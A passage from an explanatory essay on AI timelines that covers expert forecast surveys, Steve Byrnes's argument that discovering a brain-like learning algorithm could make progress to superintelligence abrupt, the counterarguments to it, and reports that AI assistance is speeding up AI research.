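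Expert forecasts have also shifted a lot. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would outperform people at every task. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. Forecasts that change this much in a year are weak evidence about whether a mechanism is missing.

### Why a missing mechanism could make progress sudden

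In *Foom & Doom* (2025), Steve Byrnes argues that a fairly simple, undiscovered learning algorithm underlies human intelligence, and that language models will not grow into a substitute. People who believe that AI lacks a brain mechanism usually conclude that human-level AI is far away. Byrnes accepts most of their premise but draws nearly the opposite conclusion.

Byrnes argues that the cortex has one general way of learning, which was enough for people to build farms, cities and rockets with brains that had hardly changed. If somebody finds that algorithm, an AI that uses it will not need separate inventions for physics, business and engineering. It could also learn without first copying millions of people. Byrnes guesses that once such a system does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence may take only 0 to 30 person-years of further research, which a team of 30 could do in a year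 or less.

In that case, slow progress would not show that the discovery is far off, and past trends would give no warning of it. Suppose researchers have a 5% chance of finding the algorithm in any given year. The average wait is 20 years, but the chance of a discovery within the next five is $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23%, however many years have already passed without one.

Progress could be less abrupt than this. Like backpropagation, a brain-like algorithm might have to wait years for better computers and more data before it worked well. Byrnes himself thinks that human behaviour also depends on a complicated set of innate rewards, which somebody would have to design or replace. Mathematical results from 2026 suggest that language models can go further beyond imitation than he argues they can. They might reach human-level ability first, which would make the missing algorithm less important.

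AI systems might also help to find the missing mechanisms. The Rundown AI reports that researchers OpenAI interviewed credited people with the ideas they sampled from GPT-6 Astra, but said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra. The same article describes METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on clearly defined tasks, with AI assistance probably responsible for most of the increase. nostalgebraist attributes the increase to Anthropic's late start on large-scale reinforcement learning, which would mean AI assistance contributed less.

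Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that such evidence is reason to expect the full automation of AI research sooner, and to think it somewhat more likely that AI progress will then accelerate further progress. If so, the search for an equivalent of the brain's mechanisms could speed up while brain research continues at the pace of animal experiments.

Agents are poor at open-ended research, but the search for a learning rule is partly verifiable. A program can train a network with each proposed rule and measure how much it learns from a fixed amount of experience. But a good rule may look useless in a small network, and testing thousands of unpromising rules at full scale would take a great deal of computing power, which OpenAI already names as a limit on its research.
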